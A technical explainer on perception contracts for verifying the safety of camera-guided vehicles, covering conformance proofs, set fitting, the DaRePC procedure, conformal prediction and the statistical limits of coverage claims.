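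*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) addresses a continuous form of the same problem for systems with linear dynamics. A network is likely to be most accurate near its training data, but its errors can drive the vehicle to states farther from that data, where the errors may grow. By the paper's main theorem, if the controller keeps the effect of perception errors on the motion small enough, there is an invariant set around the training data in which the errors stay bounded.

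A single non-conforming reading breaks the induction. The next state may lie outside S(t+1), and from then on the proof no longer covers the run. In the landing study, the contract was designed to cover at least 90% of readings. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings within the approved conditions. All 30 met the safety requirement, but one left the computed reachable set, so the proof did not guarantee that run's safety. With full conformance, no run could have left the set.

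### No statistics, and two separate checks

The substitution proof uses no probabilities, so it needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed or whether they are independent. In the lane example, the car would usually stay well within 0.5 m if the errors were random and independent, but the bound does not rely on that independence.

Existing verification tools also apply, which Mitra and colleagues call the key benefit of perception contracts. Li and colleagues used Verse, a general reachability tool, to analyse a landing aircraft with six state variables and a nonlinear model of motion. They also analysed a racing drone with twelve state variables that flies through a series of gates.

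The division into two conditions helps when engineers change part of the system. The correctness proof does not depend on the network, so if they retrain or replace the network, they only have to check that the new one conforms to the same sets. If they change the controller, they have to prove correctness again, but they can still use the old conformance data as long as the new controller keeps the vehicle within the states those data cover.

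This last point assumes that a reading depends only on the present state and environment. The drone's perception module combines the current image with information from earlier ones, so its accuracy depends on the path flown. Rapid turns in particular can affect it. Li and colleagues therefore collected their data along the planned path. A different path through the same positions could produce different errors, and engineers would then have to check conformance again even though the network had not changed.

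### How large the sets can be

If a perception module conforms to one model, it also conforms to any model with larger sets, whereas a system that is safe under one model is also safe under any model with smaller sets.

The two useless extremes lie at opposite ends of this trade-off. If M(x) contains every possible reading, conformance is certain, but in the lane example a reading of 10 m would make the car move 5 m sideways in one step. At the other extreme, M(x) contains exactly the readings that the real module can return in state x:

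M(x) = { h(s(x, e)) : e is in the stated range of environments }

This is the smallest model that depends only on the state and satisfies conformance, but writing down its sets requires analysing the camera and the network.

Sets smaller than this can give a false impression of safety. If M(x) contains only the true value, the analyst proves only that the car is safe with a perfect sensor, and the real module violates conformance at its first error. If M(x) is empty, the model has no next state, so it can never reach an unsafe one. The safety proof then succeeds trivially, and only the conformance check reveals that it doesn't apply to the real system.

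A useful model lies between the two extremes. Suppose the network's largest error in the lane example is 0.25 m. Any r from 0.25 to 0.6 gives a perception contract for the requirement |x| ≤ 0.8. With r = 0.6, a retrained network with errors of up to 0.6 m would still conform. Reducing r to 0.25 lowers the long-run bound to 0.45 m, but a slightly less accurate network would violate the contract. If the network sometimes makes errors of more than 0.6 m in both directions throughout the lane, no choice of r satisfies both conditions.

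### Runs that cannot happen

The main drawback of the approach is that it allows a new reading from the set at every step, regardless of the previous one. A real car usually drives for a while in roughly constant light on the same kind of road, so its errors are similar from one moment to the next. The model also includes runs in which the error jumps from one end of the set to the other with every image.

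In the lane example this costs nothing, because a constant error is already the worst case. The result is different for a car that corrects too strongly:

x′ = x − 1.5z + d

Suppose worn paint on one side of the road makes every reading 0.3 m too large, and worn paint on the other side makes every reading 0.3 m too small. The error is constant on any given road. A car that starts in the centre then stays within 0.55 m of it, however the wind varies within its limit of 0.1 m.

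A model that depends only on the state has to allow both errors at every step. The first reading may be 0.3 m too large, which moves the car to −0.55 m if the wind pushes the same way. The second may be 0.3 m too small, and with the wind reversed the car ends up at 0.275 + 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.825 m, past the lane marking. Neither road produces this run. The car is safe on both roads, but no perception contract that depends only on the state can prove this, because even the smallest conforming sets contain both readings.

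The sets can instead depend on the environment, as in Hsieh and colleagues' earlier definition, with a separate proof for each kind of road. That rules out the impossible run in this example. But when the environment covers a continuous range of light levels, the analyst has to divide the range into blocks and analyze each one separately. These proofs also don't cover a run in which the environment moves from one block to another. A proof with M(x) alone does, because conformance holds for every environment in the range at every step. The freedom that admits impossible runs therefore also lets the proof cover real changes during a run, such as a cloud passing in front of the sun or a change in road surface.

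Methods that model the images themselves also let the environment vary freely from step to step. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) defines the reachable set with a freely chosen environment at each step. Akinwande and colleagues train an image generator on simulated runs in which conditions such as lighting stay constant, but their verification procedure lets those conditions take any value in their range independently at every step.

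### Reachable sets that grow during the computation

A proof can also fail because the tool includes states that even the model cannot reach. In the lane example with r = 0.3, offsets up to 0.8 m give readings from −1.1 to 1.1 m. A simple tool that treats the two ranges as independent pairs an offset of 0.8 m with a reading of −1.1 m and computes a next offset of up to 0.8 + 0.55 + 0.1 = 1.45 m. But a car at 0.8 m can only receive readings from 0.5 to 1.1 m, so the true maximum under the model is 0.65 m.

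Dividing the lane into cells 0.1 m wide restores most of this connection. In the cell from 0.7 to 0.8 m, the smallest reading is 0.4 m, and the computed maximum for the next offset falls to 0.7 m. The tool introduces a second error by rounding each result outward to whole cells before the next step. From 0.7 m, it computes a maximum of 0.65 m and rounds it up to 0.7 m. The computed set therefore never shrinks below 0.7 m, although the model's long-run bound is 0.5 m.

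Cai and colleagues call these the one-step error and the multi-step error, and measured their effect on larger systems by comparing an earlier grid method with their own. Their method treats perception, controller and dynamics as one function and follows it over several steps before rounding. For a taxiing aircraft, the earlier method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. For an emergency-braking car, whose images had 24 times as many pixels, the earlier method could not prove any starting state safe, while theirs could.

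Following more steps at once makes each calculation harder, so analysts use it selectively. Akinwande and colleagues first search for an unsafe run by simulation, then compute the reachable set step by step, and follow several steps together only for the cases that remain. They also work backward from the unsafe states to show that the vehicle cannot reach them in the time left. On the greyscale version of the braking problem, Cai and colleagues' method had left 38% of the state space undecided, and the combined procedure decided all of it. Both studies used generated images instead of sets of readings, but the same two errors arise when a tool works with M.

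Sets that vary with the state can be much tighter than one set for the whole lane, but they complicate the analysis because a computed reachable set may overlap several regions with different error bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* treats each region as an additional mode of the system, so the computation can branch at every step, and each branch needs its own analysis. The method merges branches whose reachable sets overlap. Merging adds some states that the model cannot reach, but without it some computations would take too long to finish.

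## Deriving the allowed set from the safety requirement

Writing down a perception contract requires numerical values for the sets. Hsieh and colleagues take the centres of their discs from data and the radii from the safety requirement. They published this method in a 2021 preprint and a revised 2022 journal version.

### Centres from data, radii from the requirement

The analyst starts with an invariant that holds when the car receives perfect readings, divides the states into cells, and calculates one disc of allowed readings for each cell.

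To find the disc's centre, engineers run the perception module on images taken in that cell and record each reading with the true values z*. Existing labelled images from training or testing the network can be used for this. Linear regression then finds the matrix A_i and vector b_i that bring A_i·z* + b_i closest to the recorded readings. The centre therefore includes the network's average bias in that cell.

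The radius comes from the controller and the dynamics. A reading z is unsafe in state x if it moves the car out of the invariant I, which means that f(x, g(z)) is not in I. An optimisation program searches all states in the cell and all possible readings for the unsafe reading closest to the centre:

r* = min ‖z − (A_i·z* + b_i)‖, over all x in cell i and all z with f(x, g(z)) not in I

A disc with a radius below r* contains no unsafe reading, whichever state in the cell the car is in. Hsieh and colleagues use the commercial solver Gurobi, which returns an estimate of r* and a bound on the estimate's error. They subtract the bound from the estimate so that numerical error cannot make the disc too large. If the solver proves that a cell has no unsafe readings, they set the radius to infinity, which allows any network output in that cell.

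The earlier lane example has dynamics x′ = x − 0.5z + d, with a crosswind d of up to 0.1 m per step and the invariant |x| ≤ 0.8. Suppose the network returns 80% of the true offset on average, so the centre is 0.8x. A reading z keeps the car inside the invariant for any crosswind in this range if it lies between 2x − 1.4 and 2x + 1.4. At x = 0.8, the centre is 0.64 m and the smallest safe reading is 0.2 m, so readings become unsafe 0.44 m below the centre. At x = 0.7, this distance is 0.56 m.

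A cell from 0.6 to 0.8 m gets a radius just under 0.44 m, because the radius must suit the worst state in the cell. If the analyst splits the cell at 0.7 m, the inner half gets a radius just under 0.56 m. Smaller cells allow larger discs, and the regression line also fits the readings better over a shorter range.

In theory, the discs satisfy the correctness condition by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also used CBMC to confirm the invariant on the C code of the controller and dynamics, with the discs replacing LaneNet.

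### The car and the crop robot

The main case study is the simulated electric car from the earlier sections. It drives at 2.8 metres per second in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, and receives ten images a second. As the requirement, Hsieh and colleagues chose a tracking error that must never increase from one step to the next:

V(d, ψ) = √(d² + ψ²)

Here d is the true offset in metres and ψ is the true heading difference in radians. The cells cover offsets up to 1.2 m and headings up to 15 degrees, in grids of 8×5, 8×10 and 8×20. A shrinking V keeps the car in its lane only while the car stays in cells that have discs. V can shrink while the heading goes past 15 degrees, so a complete argument also has to rule that out or extend the grid to larger headings.

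Hsieh and colleagues drew images at random from each cell, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. For each grid, they computed one model with all three roads and one with only the two-lane road, six in total. Computing each model took 4.5 to 22.5 minutes, or 7 to 10 seconds per cell.

They then measured the fraction of LaneNet's readings in each cell that fell inside the discs. They call this fraction precision, and it is the cell's coverage under uniform sampling. Coverage rose as the cells became smaller, and several cells of the 8×20 grid exceeded 90%. It also rose when they tested only on the two-lane road, because the readings scattered less there. But it was close to zero in a patch of cells around the lane centre, and low in the two corners of the grid where the car is far off centre and points outward.

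They also simulated 50 three-second runs that began 0.6 to 0.9 m off centre, feeding the controller a random reading from the coarsest model's disc at each step. On average, the car's true tracking error was close to its error with LaneNet. This suggests that the discs approximate the network's typical behaviour, but the safety proof depends on the worst reading in each disc, which random draws seldom pick.

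The second vehicle is a farm robot that drives between rows of crops 76 cm apart. Its vision system, CropFollow, estimates the robot's offset and heading with ResNet-18, a standard image network. A state is unsafe if the robot is more than 38 cm from the middle, where it hits the plants, or turned by more than 30 degrees, where the network's estimates become very inaccurate. Hsieh and colleagues used grids of 5×5 to 20×20 cells and images from five simulated fields of corn and tobacco at different growth stages, and found almost the same pattern. Smaller cells had higher coverage, and the discs failed in two corners and in a band through the middle of the grid.

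A grid suits a reading of two numbers, but the number of cells grows exponentially as the reading includes more numbers. Hsieh and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the car's states into four quadrants and eight nested bands of V, where the analyst can freely choose the number of bands. Coverage was low in the same places as with the grid.

### What 300 images per cell can establish

The measured coverage p̂ of a cell comes from a sample, so the true coverage p may be lower. If the N test images are independent draws from the stated distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

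p ≥ p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images per cell. With N = 300 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.062. A measured coverage of 95% then supports a true coverage of at least 88.8%. Claiming a true coverage of at least 90% requires a measured coverage of at least 96.2%.

Each of these claims holds with 90% probability, but only for one cell at a time. Among the 160 cells of the finest grid, as many as 16 such claims could be wrong on average. For a joint claim, in which all 160 bounds hold together with 90% probability, the analyst can divide the permitted 10% among the cells. That gives δ = 0.1/160, and the margin becomes

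√( ln(1600) / 600 ) ≈ 0.11

With this margin, even a cell where all 300 readings fall inside the disc supports a lower bound of only 89% on true coverage. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound of 97.6%. To get the original margin of 0.062 in a joint claim based on Hoeffding's inequality, engineers would need about 960 images per cell, or 154,000 in total instead of 48,000.

All these figures are for the simulated distribution, in which every state in a cell and every listed environment is equally likely. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating coverage as the probability that the car is safe, since the states and environments may occur in quite different proportions in real driving.

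### Why the discs fail near the lane centre

It seems odd that the method fails where the car is safest. The cause is the requirement that the tracking error never increase.

In the lane example without wind, a reading at a positive offset x satisfies the requirement |x′| ≤ |x| only if it lies between 0 and 4x. At an offset of 50 cm, any reading from 0 to 2 m is acceptable. At 1 cm, the reading has to lie between 0 and 4 cm, and at the exact centre it has to be 0. If the network's readings are 5 cm too large on average, the disc at an offset of 1 cm is centred on 6 cm, which is itself an unsafe reading.

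Hsieh and colleagues describe both forms of this failure. If the regression centre is close to the truth, the radius shrinks almost to zero and LaneNet's readings nearly always miss the disc. If the centre is unsafe, the allowed set is empty and its coverage is zero. Since an empty set trivially passes the correctness check, only the coverage measurement reveals the problem.

They compare the car to a controller that cannot bring a system exactly to its target because its measurements have fixed resolution. They add that the failure matters less here because a centred and aligned car is safe. They judge the danger fairly, since the car would have to cross the outer cells before leaving its lane. But a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre, so the proof does not cover most ordinary driving.

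Hsieh and colleagues eliminated the patch of failed cells around the centre by weakening the requirement. They required only that V stay below 1.27, rather than that it never increase. This bound still keeps the car well inside a lane four metres wide. The car travels only 28 cm in a tenth of a second, so no reading can push V from nearly zero past 1.27 in that time. The allowed set near the centre therefore contains every reading, and the network's accuracy there doesn't matter for that single step.

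The two corners still failed under the weaker rule because of errors in the network itself. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) later confirmed this for the same car in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. They found that LaneNet often fails when the car is at the edge of the road and faces away from the lane, and that the controller then steers it off the road.

### Convergence to a region

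The rule V ≤ 1.27 keeps the car in its lane but no longer guarantees that it moves toward the centre. A driver would want some of that guarantee back. Control engineers express such a guarantee with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that decreases along every run. V had this role above but failed because it had to decrease all the way to a single point.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, require convergence to a region instead. They work in continuous time, so f gives the velocity of the state rather than the next state, and an allowed reading leads to a set of possible velocities, f(x, M(x)). Their target region X* contains the states where V is at most some constant c. Outside it, V has to decrease for every allowed reading:

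∇V(x)·w ≤ −W(x), for every x outside X* and every velocity w in f(x, M(x))

The left side is the rate at which V changes when the state moves with velocity w. Since W is positive everywhere outside X*, the condition makes V fall there, so every run of the model approaches the region. A run already inside cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c, where the condition makes it fall. If the perception module conforms to M, the same holds for the real system.

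The lane example also has such a region. With a perception error of up to 0.3 m, it extends half a metre to either side of the centre, which is the long-run bound calculated earlier. Within this region, the condition does not require the network's readings to be exact.

Li and colleagues apply this to the camera-guided aircraft landing described earlier. The aircraft must come within 3.6 m of its planned path, which corresponds to V ≤ 6.48 when its orientation is correct. They take V from a controller designed for perfect readings. They then divide the states into a fine grid and use CROWN, a tool that bounds the outputs of neural networks and similar functions, to check that V decreases in every cell outside the target region. When the check fails, they narrow the range of environments and fit smaller sets.

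They found contracts and matching ranges of conditions for Gazebo images with varying light and sun angles, and for Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow cover. By definition, the contract requires every reading to lie in its set, but the algorithm fits the sets to contain a chosen fraction of the readings under the sampling distribution. The convergence proof therefore relies on readings falling in their sets more often than the samples establish.

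### A proof that any network would pass

The main objection to deriving the radius from the requirement is that the resulting proof gives no information about the network's accuracy. If engineers replaced LaneNet with a random number generator, the regression would still find a centre for each cell, the solver would still find a radius, and CBMC would still confirm the invariant, though many discs might be tiny or empty.

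An article in the science magazine Nautilus explains perception contracts with the example of a faulty speedometer. A driver who knows that it is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit. As the roboticist Luca Carlone says in the article, "You don't need perfect perception." But this driver already knows the speedometer's maximum error. The radius calculation gives only the error that the driver could tolerate, and doesn't show that the speedometer's error stays within it.

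The only evidence about LaneNet itself therefore comes from the coverage measurements, which fall well short of conformance. In a cell with 90% coverage, one reading in ten lies outside the disc, or an average of one per second at ten images a second. A single such reading breaks the induction in the safety proof. Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the system is safe in the well-covered cells, because the model there is "likely to be an exact abstraction" of the perception module. Their figures do not support this conclusion, since 90% coverage means that some readings lie outside the discs, and the car also passes through neighbouring cells where coverage is lower.

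A reading outside the disc can still be safe. In the lane example at x = 0.8, the disc allows readings from 0.2 to 1.08 m, but every reading from 0.2 to 3.0 m keeps the car inside the invariant. The disc ends at 1.08 m because it must extend equally far on both sides of its centre. The car may therefore be safe even when coverage is too low for the proof to apply.

The method gives engineers a specification they can test. For example, they can check whether a reading taken 70 cm off centre lies in the disc for that cell. The coverage maps also show them where to improve the network and in which conditions to restrict its use.

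The change in terminology between the two versions reflects the objection. In the preprint, Hsieh and colleagues call M an "abstraction", which in program verification means an over-approximation of the real system. Using that term amounts to claiming conformance, although they state that they will offer only statistical evidence for it. In the journal version, they call M an "approximate abstraction" and acknowledge in a footnote that the constructed model may not meet the definition of an abstraction. They also describe their safety proof as depending on the "strong assumption" that M over-approximates perception.

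### Assumptions derived without the network

If the safety requirement determines how much error is tolerable, an analyst could derive the allowed set without data from the network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu et al., 2023) does this for a taxiing aircraft. It replaces the camera and network with a model that may return any estimate in any state, then uses an algorithm to compute which estimates must be excluded to keep the aircraft safe. The result is the weakest assumption, which rules out no more behaviour than safety requires. Mitra and colleagues explain that it describes the output sequences of every possible network that would keep the aircraft safe.

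In the lane example, the weakest assumption for one step allows all readings from 2x − 1.4 to 2x + 1.4. Hsieh and colleagues' discs are simpler sets that fit inside such a range and lie around the readings the network tends to return. Li and colleagues regard weakest assumptions as analogous to perception contracts, but note that the assumptions are "completely agnostic" of the actual perception module. Engineers can therefore derive them before any network exists and use them as requirements for training it.

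The aircraft model is much coarser than the car's, with only three classes of offset and three of heading, and each step is a transition between these classes. With so few possibilities, the assumption can apply to whole sequences of estimates. Whether an estimate is acceptable can then depend on earlier estimates, which discs that depend only on the present state cannot express.

The assumption can also serve as a monitor during operation if the analysts state it only in terms of estimates, because the aircraft does not know its true state. The analysts use a probabilistic model of the network to measure how permissive the assumption is. In that model, the network identifies one of the heading classes correctly only 51.6% of the time. Conformance must be checked separately here too, because an assumption derived without the network does not show whether a particular network meets it.

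### Contracts learned from examples

Astorga and colleagues also used the network's data, but did not require the contract to be made of discs. They wanted a contract of any shape that contains every recorded reading that preserves the invariant. They call the set of all combinations of true values and estimates that preserve the invariant the maximal set, and note that it may be too complicated to write down in a reasonable logic. Their contracts are decision trees built from simple inequalities between the true values and the estimates.

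The procedure alternates between a learner and Gurobi. The learner builds a tree that accepts all the safe recorded readings. Gurobi then searches for a reading that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds it as a negative example and builds a new tree. The procedure ends when Gurobi finds no such reading.

One of the published trees shows why the shape of the allowed set matters. It applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m to the left of the centre and already points back toward it. The tree limits errors that would steer the car further left but leaves some errors to the right unlimited, because they only bring the car back faster. A disc has to exclude equally large errors on both sides.

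Astorga and colleagues also relaxed the requirement near the lane centre, allowing V to rise as long as it stays below 1.0. Every recorded reading satisfied the strict requirement in 22 of the 40 cells, and the relaxed one in 30. In the other 10, some of LaneNet's readings violated even the relaxed requirement, so no contract could satisfy both conditions. When the car's speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, trees that used both the true and the estimated values succeeded in all 40 cells, although in those 10 they covered only the safe readings.

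They compared their trees with Hsieh and colleagues' discs at a fixed speed. They fitted both on one type of road and tested them on three. The trees here use only the errors in offset and heading. In the table, "safe cells" are those where every recorded training reading preserves the relaxed invariant.

| | Discs | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with a result | 40 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average computing time per cell | 5.3 s | 93.7 s |
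| Safe training readings included, average over safe cells | 94.7% | 100% |
| Safe training readings included, worst safe cell | 64.2% | 100% |
| Test score, average over safe cells | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Test score, worst safe cell | 71.4% | 99.0% |
| Test score, average over other cells | 56.8% | 96.4% |

The test score is the share of readings that the contract classifies correctly. A dangerous reading that the contract rejects counts as correct, so a high score in the last row doesn't mean that the network conforms. For safety, the network must not return the dangerous reading at all. In the safe cells, the score is closer to a measure of conformance, and there the trees fit LaneNet much better than the discs do, but they take nearly 18 times as long to compute.

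The correctness proofs for the trees also have a gap. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returns counterexamples that the tree already excludes. Astorga and colleagues therefore check Gurobi's counterexamples with a second solver, Z3. If every counterexample is false, they accept the tree but concede that they have not technically proved it safe.

They also used the trees to check readings from 800 simulated 20-second runs. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, and the car, which was in the right-hand lane, did not correct its course. At low speed this error did not violate the invariant, so an engineer watching only the car's motion would have accepted the reading. The contract rejected it because the same reading would have violated the invariant at higher speeds. Such checks need the true position, so they suit test tracks and simulators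 better than ordinary roads.

Even with these improvements, conformance was still checked by testing. Astorga and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody can prove it formally, and Miao and colleagues still described it in 2026 as something engineers validate from data. Researchers meanwhile extended perception contracts from cars and farm robots to landing aircraft, racing drones and drones flying in formation. For the landing aircraft and the racing drones, Li and colleagues reversed the order of work in 2023, first setting the size of the sets from the network's measured errors and then checking whether the vehicle was safe under them.

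## Fitting the set to measured perception errors

Li and colleagues call their procedure DaRePC, short for data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts. Engineers choose the coverage in advance and fit sets that achieve it. If the vehicle isn't safe with sets of that size, they remove some lighting or weather conditions and fit smaller sets. The procedure produces a contract and the range of conditions for which the safety proof succeeds.

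### A centre and a radius from regression

Each set is a ball with centre M_c(x) and radius M_r(x), both of which depend on the true state. The engineers pick a target coverage p, a safety margin ε and a probability δ that the coverage claim is wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, the formula used earlier for single cells, then gives the number of images:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For the landing aircraft, Li and colleagues chose p = 90%, ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. These values require about 34,500 images, which they rounded up to 40,000. Halving ε would quadruple the number of images required.

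The engineers draw n combinations of state and environment from a chosen distribution, simulate an image for each and record the reading. Ordinary regression on these readings gives the centre. To find the radius, they measure how far each reading lies from its centre, then use quantile regression to fit a curve that has a share p + ε (here 91%) of these distances below it.

Quantile regression penalises each point above the curve by 0.91 per unit of distance and each point below it by 0.09. Raising a flat curve slightly therefore adds 0.09 per unit for every point below it and removes 0.91 per unit for every point above it. These changes balance when 91% of the points lie below the curve. The same penalty works for a radius that varies with the state, so the ball can be larger where the network is less consistent.

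The coverage is an average over all states and conditions in the range, so a contract with 90% coverage overall may include nearly every reading in good light but far fewer in poor light.

### Removing conditions until the proof succeeds

With the contract in place, DaRePC computes the model's reachable set and compares it with the requirement, which for the landing aircraft is the sequence of shrinking boxes. There are three possible outcomes:

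- The reachable set stays inside the boxes at every step. The procedure ends and returns the contract with the current range of conditions.
- Part of the reachable set leaves a box. The procedure splits the set of starting positions in two, removes some conditions and fits a new contract to the rest.
- At some step, the entire reachable set lies outside its box. The procedure returns these starting positions and conditions as a counterexample.

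Removing conditions allows a smaller radius because the readings scatter less over a narrower range of them. The procedure removes the conditions in which the readings are far from the true values. It always keeps a nominal condition, in which the engineers know of at least one safe run.

The counterexamples are stronger than the unsafe model runs discussed earlier, which the real vehicle may be unable to reproduce. Here every run of the model is outside the box at that step, so if the real aircraft's readings conform, it must be outside the box too.

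In the landing study, the conditions were ambient light intensity, from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units, and the angle of a spotlight representing the sun, from about −6 to 34 degrees relative to the runway. Nominal conditions were an intensity of 1.0 and an angle of zero. The proof succeeded after 12 rounds of removal.

The set of remaining conditions has a complicated shape. The network performed poorly in most conditions with an intensity below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also failed at nearly normal intensities of 0.95 to 1.1 when the sun was at 14 to 23 degrees, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points it looks for. At the same sun angles, it worked reliably in dim light of 0.4 to 0.6, because the sun made up for the missing ambient light. Separate limits on intensity and sun angle would have missed this interaction.

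DaRePC found a counterexample when the aircraft could start anywhere between 100 and 140 m above the ground, instead of between 118 and 122 m. After splitting the set of starting positions five times and shrinking the set of conditions eight times, it returned a group of starting positions and conditions for which it predicted failure. All 30 simulated landings from this group violated the requirement.

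The accepted conditions form a preliminary operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to operate safely. Manufacturers usually set such limits by judgement and testing, whereas here they follow from a requirement on the aircraft's path. But to stay within them, the aircraft would have to measure light intensity and sun angle in flight and look up the combination on an irregular map. The map covers only these two factors. Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for fog and rain but left it out of the paper for lack of space.

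Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always ends with either a contract or a counterexample, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. One is that the fitted sets shrink to the network's exact readings as the range of conditions narrows to the nominal one. They tested this on 80,000 readings. The sets were smaller after three rounds of removal and smaller still after six, and they still contained the nominal readings. The test doesn't show that the sets shrink to a single point. That would require the regression curve to match the network's reading in every state, which a simple curve is unlikely to do.

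### What a proof means at 70% coverage

The second vehicle was the racing drone, which flew in a photorealistic simulation of the laboratory with varying fog and light. Li and colleagues describe its perception as highly sensitive, and they lowered the target coverage to 70%.

| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target coverage | 90% | 70% |
| Margin ε and confidence 1 − δ | 1%, 99.9% | 2%, 99% |
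| Images required | about 34,500 | about 5,800 |
| Rounds of removing conditions | 12 | 23 |
| Coverage achieved by the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Coverage in new simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in removed conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

At 70% coverage, up to three readings in ten lie outside their sets, so full conformance fails on almost every flight and the safety proof does not apply to the real drone. The landing aircraft has a milder version of the same problem. In its 30 simulated landings, 410 of about 30,000 readings lay outside their sets, or about 14 per landing.

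Yet all 20 drone flights and 29 of the 30 landings stayed inside the computed reachable set. One likely reason is that the reachable set allows for the most harmful sequence of readings, whereas real errors partly cancel. Also, a reading outside its set takes the vehicle out of the reachable set only if the vehicle is already close to the edge. The model's conservatism can therefore make up for missing coverage, but Li and colleagues did not calculate by how much, so this is not a guarantee.

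The direct evidence of safety is a small number of simulated runs. After 20 safe flights out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. After 30 safe landings out of 30, it could be as high as about 10%. Engineers could have calculated both bounds from these results alone, without a contract.

The analysis was more useful for choosing the conditions. None of the 20 flights in the accepted conditions failed, while 19 of 20 failed in the removed ones. DaRePC removes the conditions with the largest errors, and the reachability check determines when to stop. Li and colleagues did not compare this method with a simpler rule, such as excluding every condition whose average error exceeds a fixed limit, so it is unclear how much the check contributed to the success.

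### Checking coverage on fresh readings

The coverage figures from DaRePC's fitting step have a statistical flaw. The step fits the set's centre and radius to the samples, then counts how many of the same samples lie inside. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a set chosen before the samples are drawn. In an extreme case, a very flexible curve for the centre could pass through all n readings with a radius of zero. The set would then cover 100% of the samples but almost no new readings.

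The error is probably small for a simple curve fitted to 40,000 images. Coverage was higher on the new landings than on the fitted samples, so they show no sign of the error, but their distribution of states was also different. Still, the stated confidence of 99.9% does not follow from the inequality.

The remedy is to hold back some of the data. Conformal prediction, mentioned earlier, does this systematically. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a method for turning any rough measure of a model's uncertainty into a rigorous one. Usually the input is an image and the output is a set of possible labels. The mathematics is the same for a sensor model, where the input is the true state and the output is a set of possible readings.

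Engineers fit M_c and M_r to one part of the data as before. For each of the n readings in the other part, they calculate a score:

s = ‖z − M_c(x)‖ − M_r(x)

The score is the distance by which the reading lies outside its ball, and it is negative for readings inside. To get a coverage of 1 − α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. They add this score, q, to the radius everywhere, so the final radius is M_r(x) + q. If the original fit was too optimistic, q is positive and the sets grow. If it was too cautious, they shrink. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same correction for intervals whose two ends come from quantile regression.

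The rule works because a new reading's score is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores, so the probability that it is one of the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the fit, but it requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, add that if the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

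A small example uses a fixed radius, so the score is simply the distance from the centre. Suppose that 19 held-back readings from the lane-keeping car have these distances in centimetres:

2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 24, 41

For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th value, 24 cm. For 95%, it is the 19th value, 41 cm. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 values, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius requires at least 99 readings for 99% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%.

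The resulting 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the engineers might have drawn. With only 19 readings, the true coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) distinguishes this guarantee, called marginal coverage, from a tolerance region, which reaches the required coverage with a stated confidence.

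DaRePC is meant to produce a tolerance region, and engineers can get one from held-back data. They would collect another 34,500 readings, calculate their scores and choose q so that 91% of the scores are at or below it. The true coverage is then at least 90% with 99.9% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality is valid here because it only has to hold at one fixed threshold, the unknown value of q at which the true coverage reaches 90%. The additional images take little effort to generate in a simulator.

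Holding back data corrects for an optimistic fit, but it does not correct for calibration data that differ from the conditions of use. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the calibration scores must be representative of those at deployment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) found no study of what happens to the guarantees of perception contracts when the images come from a different distribution.

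### From single readings to whole runs

The substitution proof needs every reading in a run to conform, and a landing involves about a thousand readings.

The union bound connects the coverage of single readings with that of whole runs. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If each of T readings falls outside its set with a probability of at most α, then

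probability that all T readings conform ≥ 1 − T·α

With 99.9% coverage at each of 100 steps, at least 90% of runs conform throughout. With 90% coverage at each step, the formula gives zero after ten steps and 1 − 10 = −9 after 100, so it provides no guarantee for runs of ten or more steps.

When the set covers 90% of readings, the share of 100-reading runs that conform depends on how the misreadings are distributed over the runs. If they all occur in the same tenth of the runs, 90% of runs conform. If every run contains ten misreadings, none conform. If misreadings are independent, about 3 runs in 100,000 conform.

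If each landing involves a thousand readings, guaranteeing 90% of landings with the union bound requires sets that cover 99.99% of errors at every step. Such sets may be too large for the safety proof to succeed.

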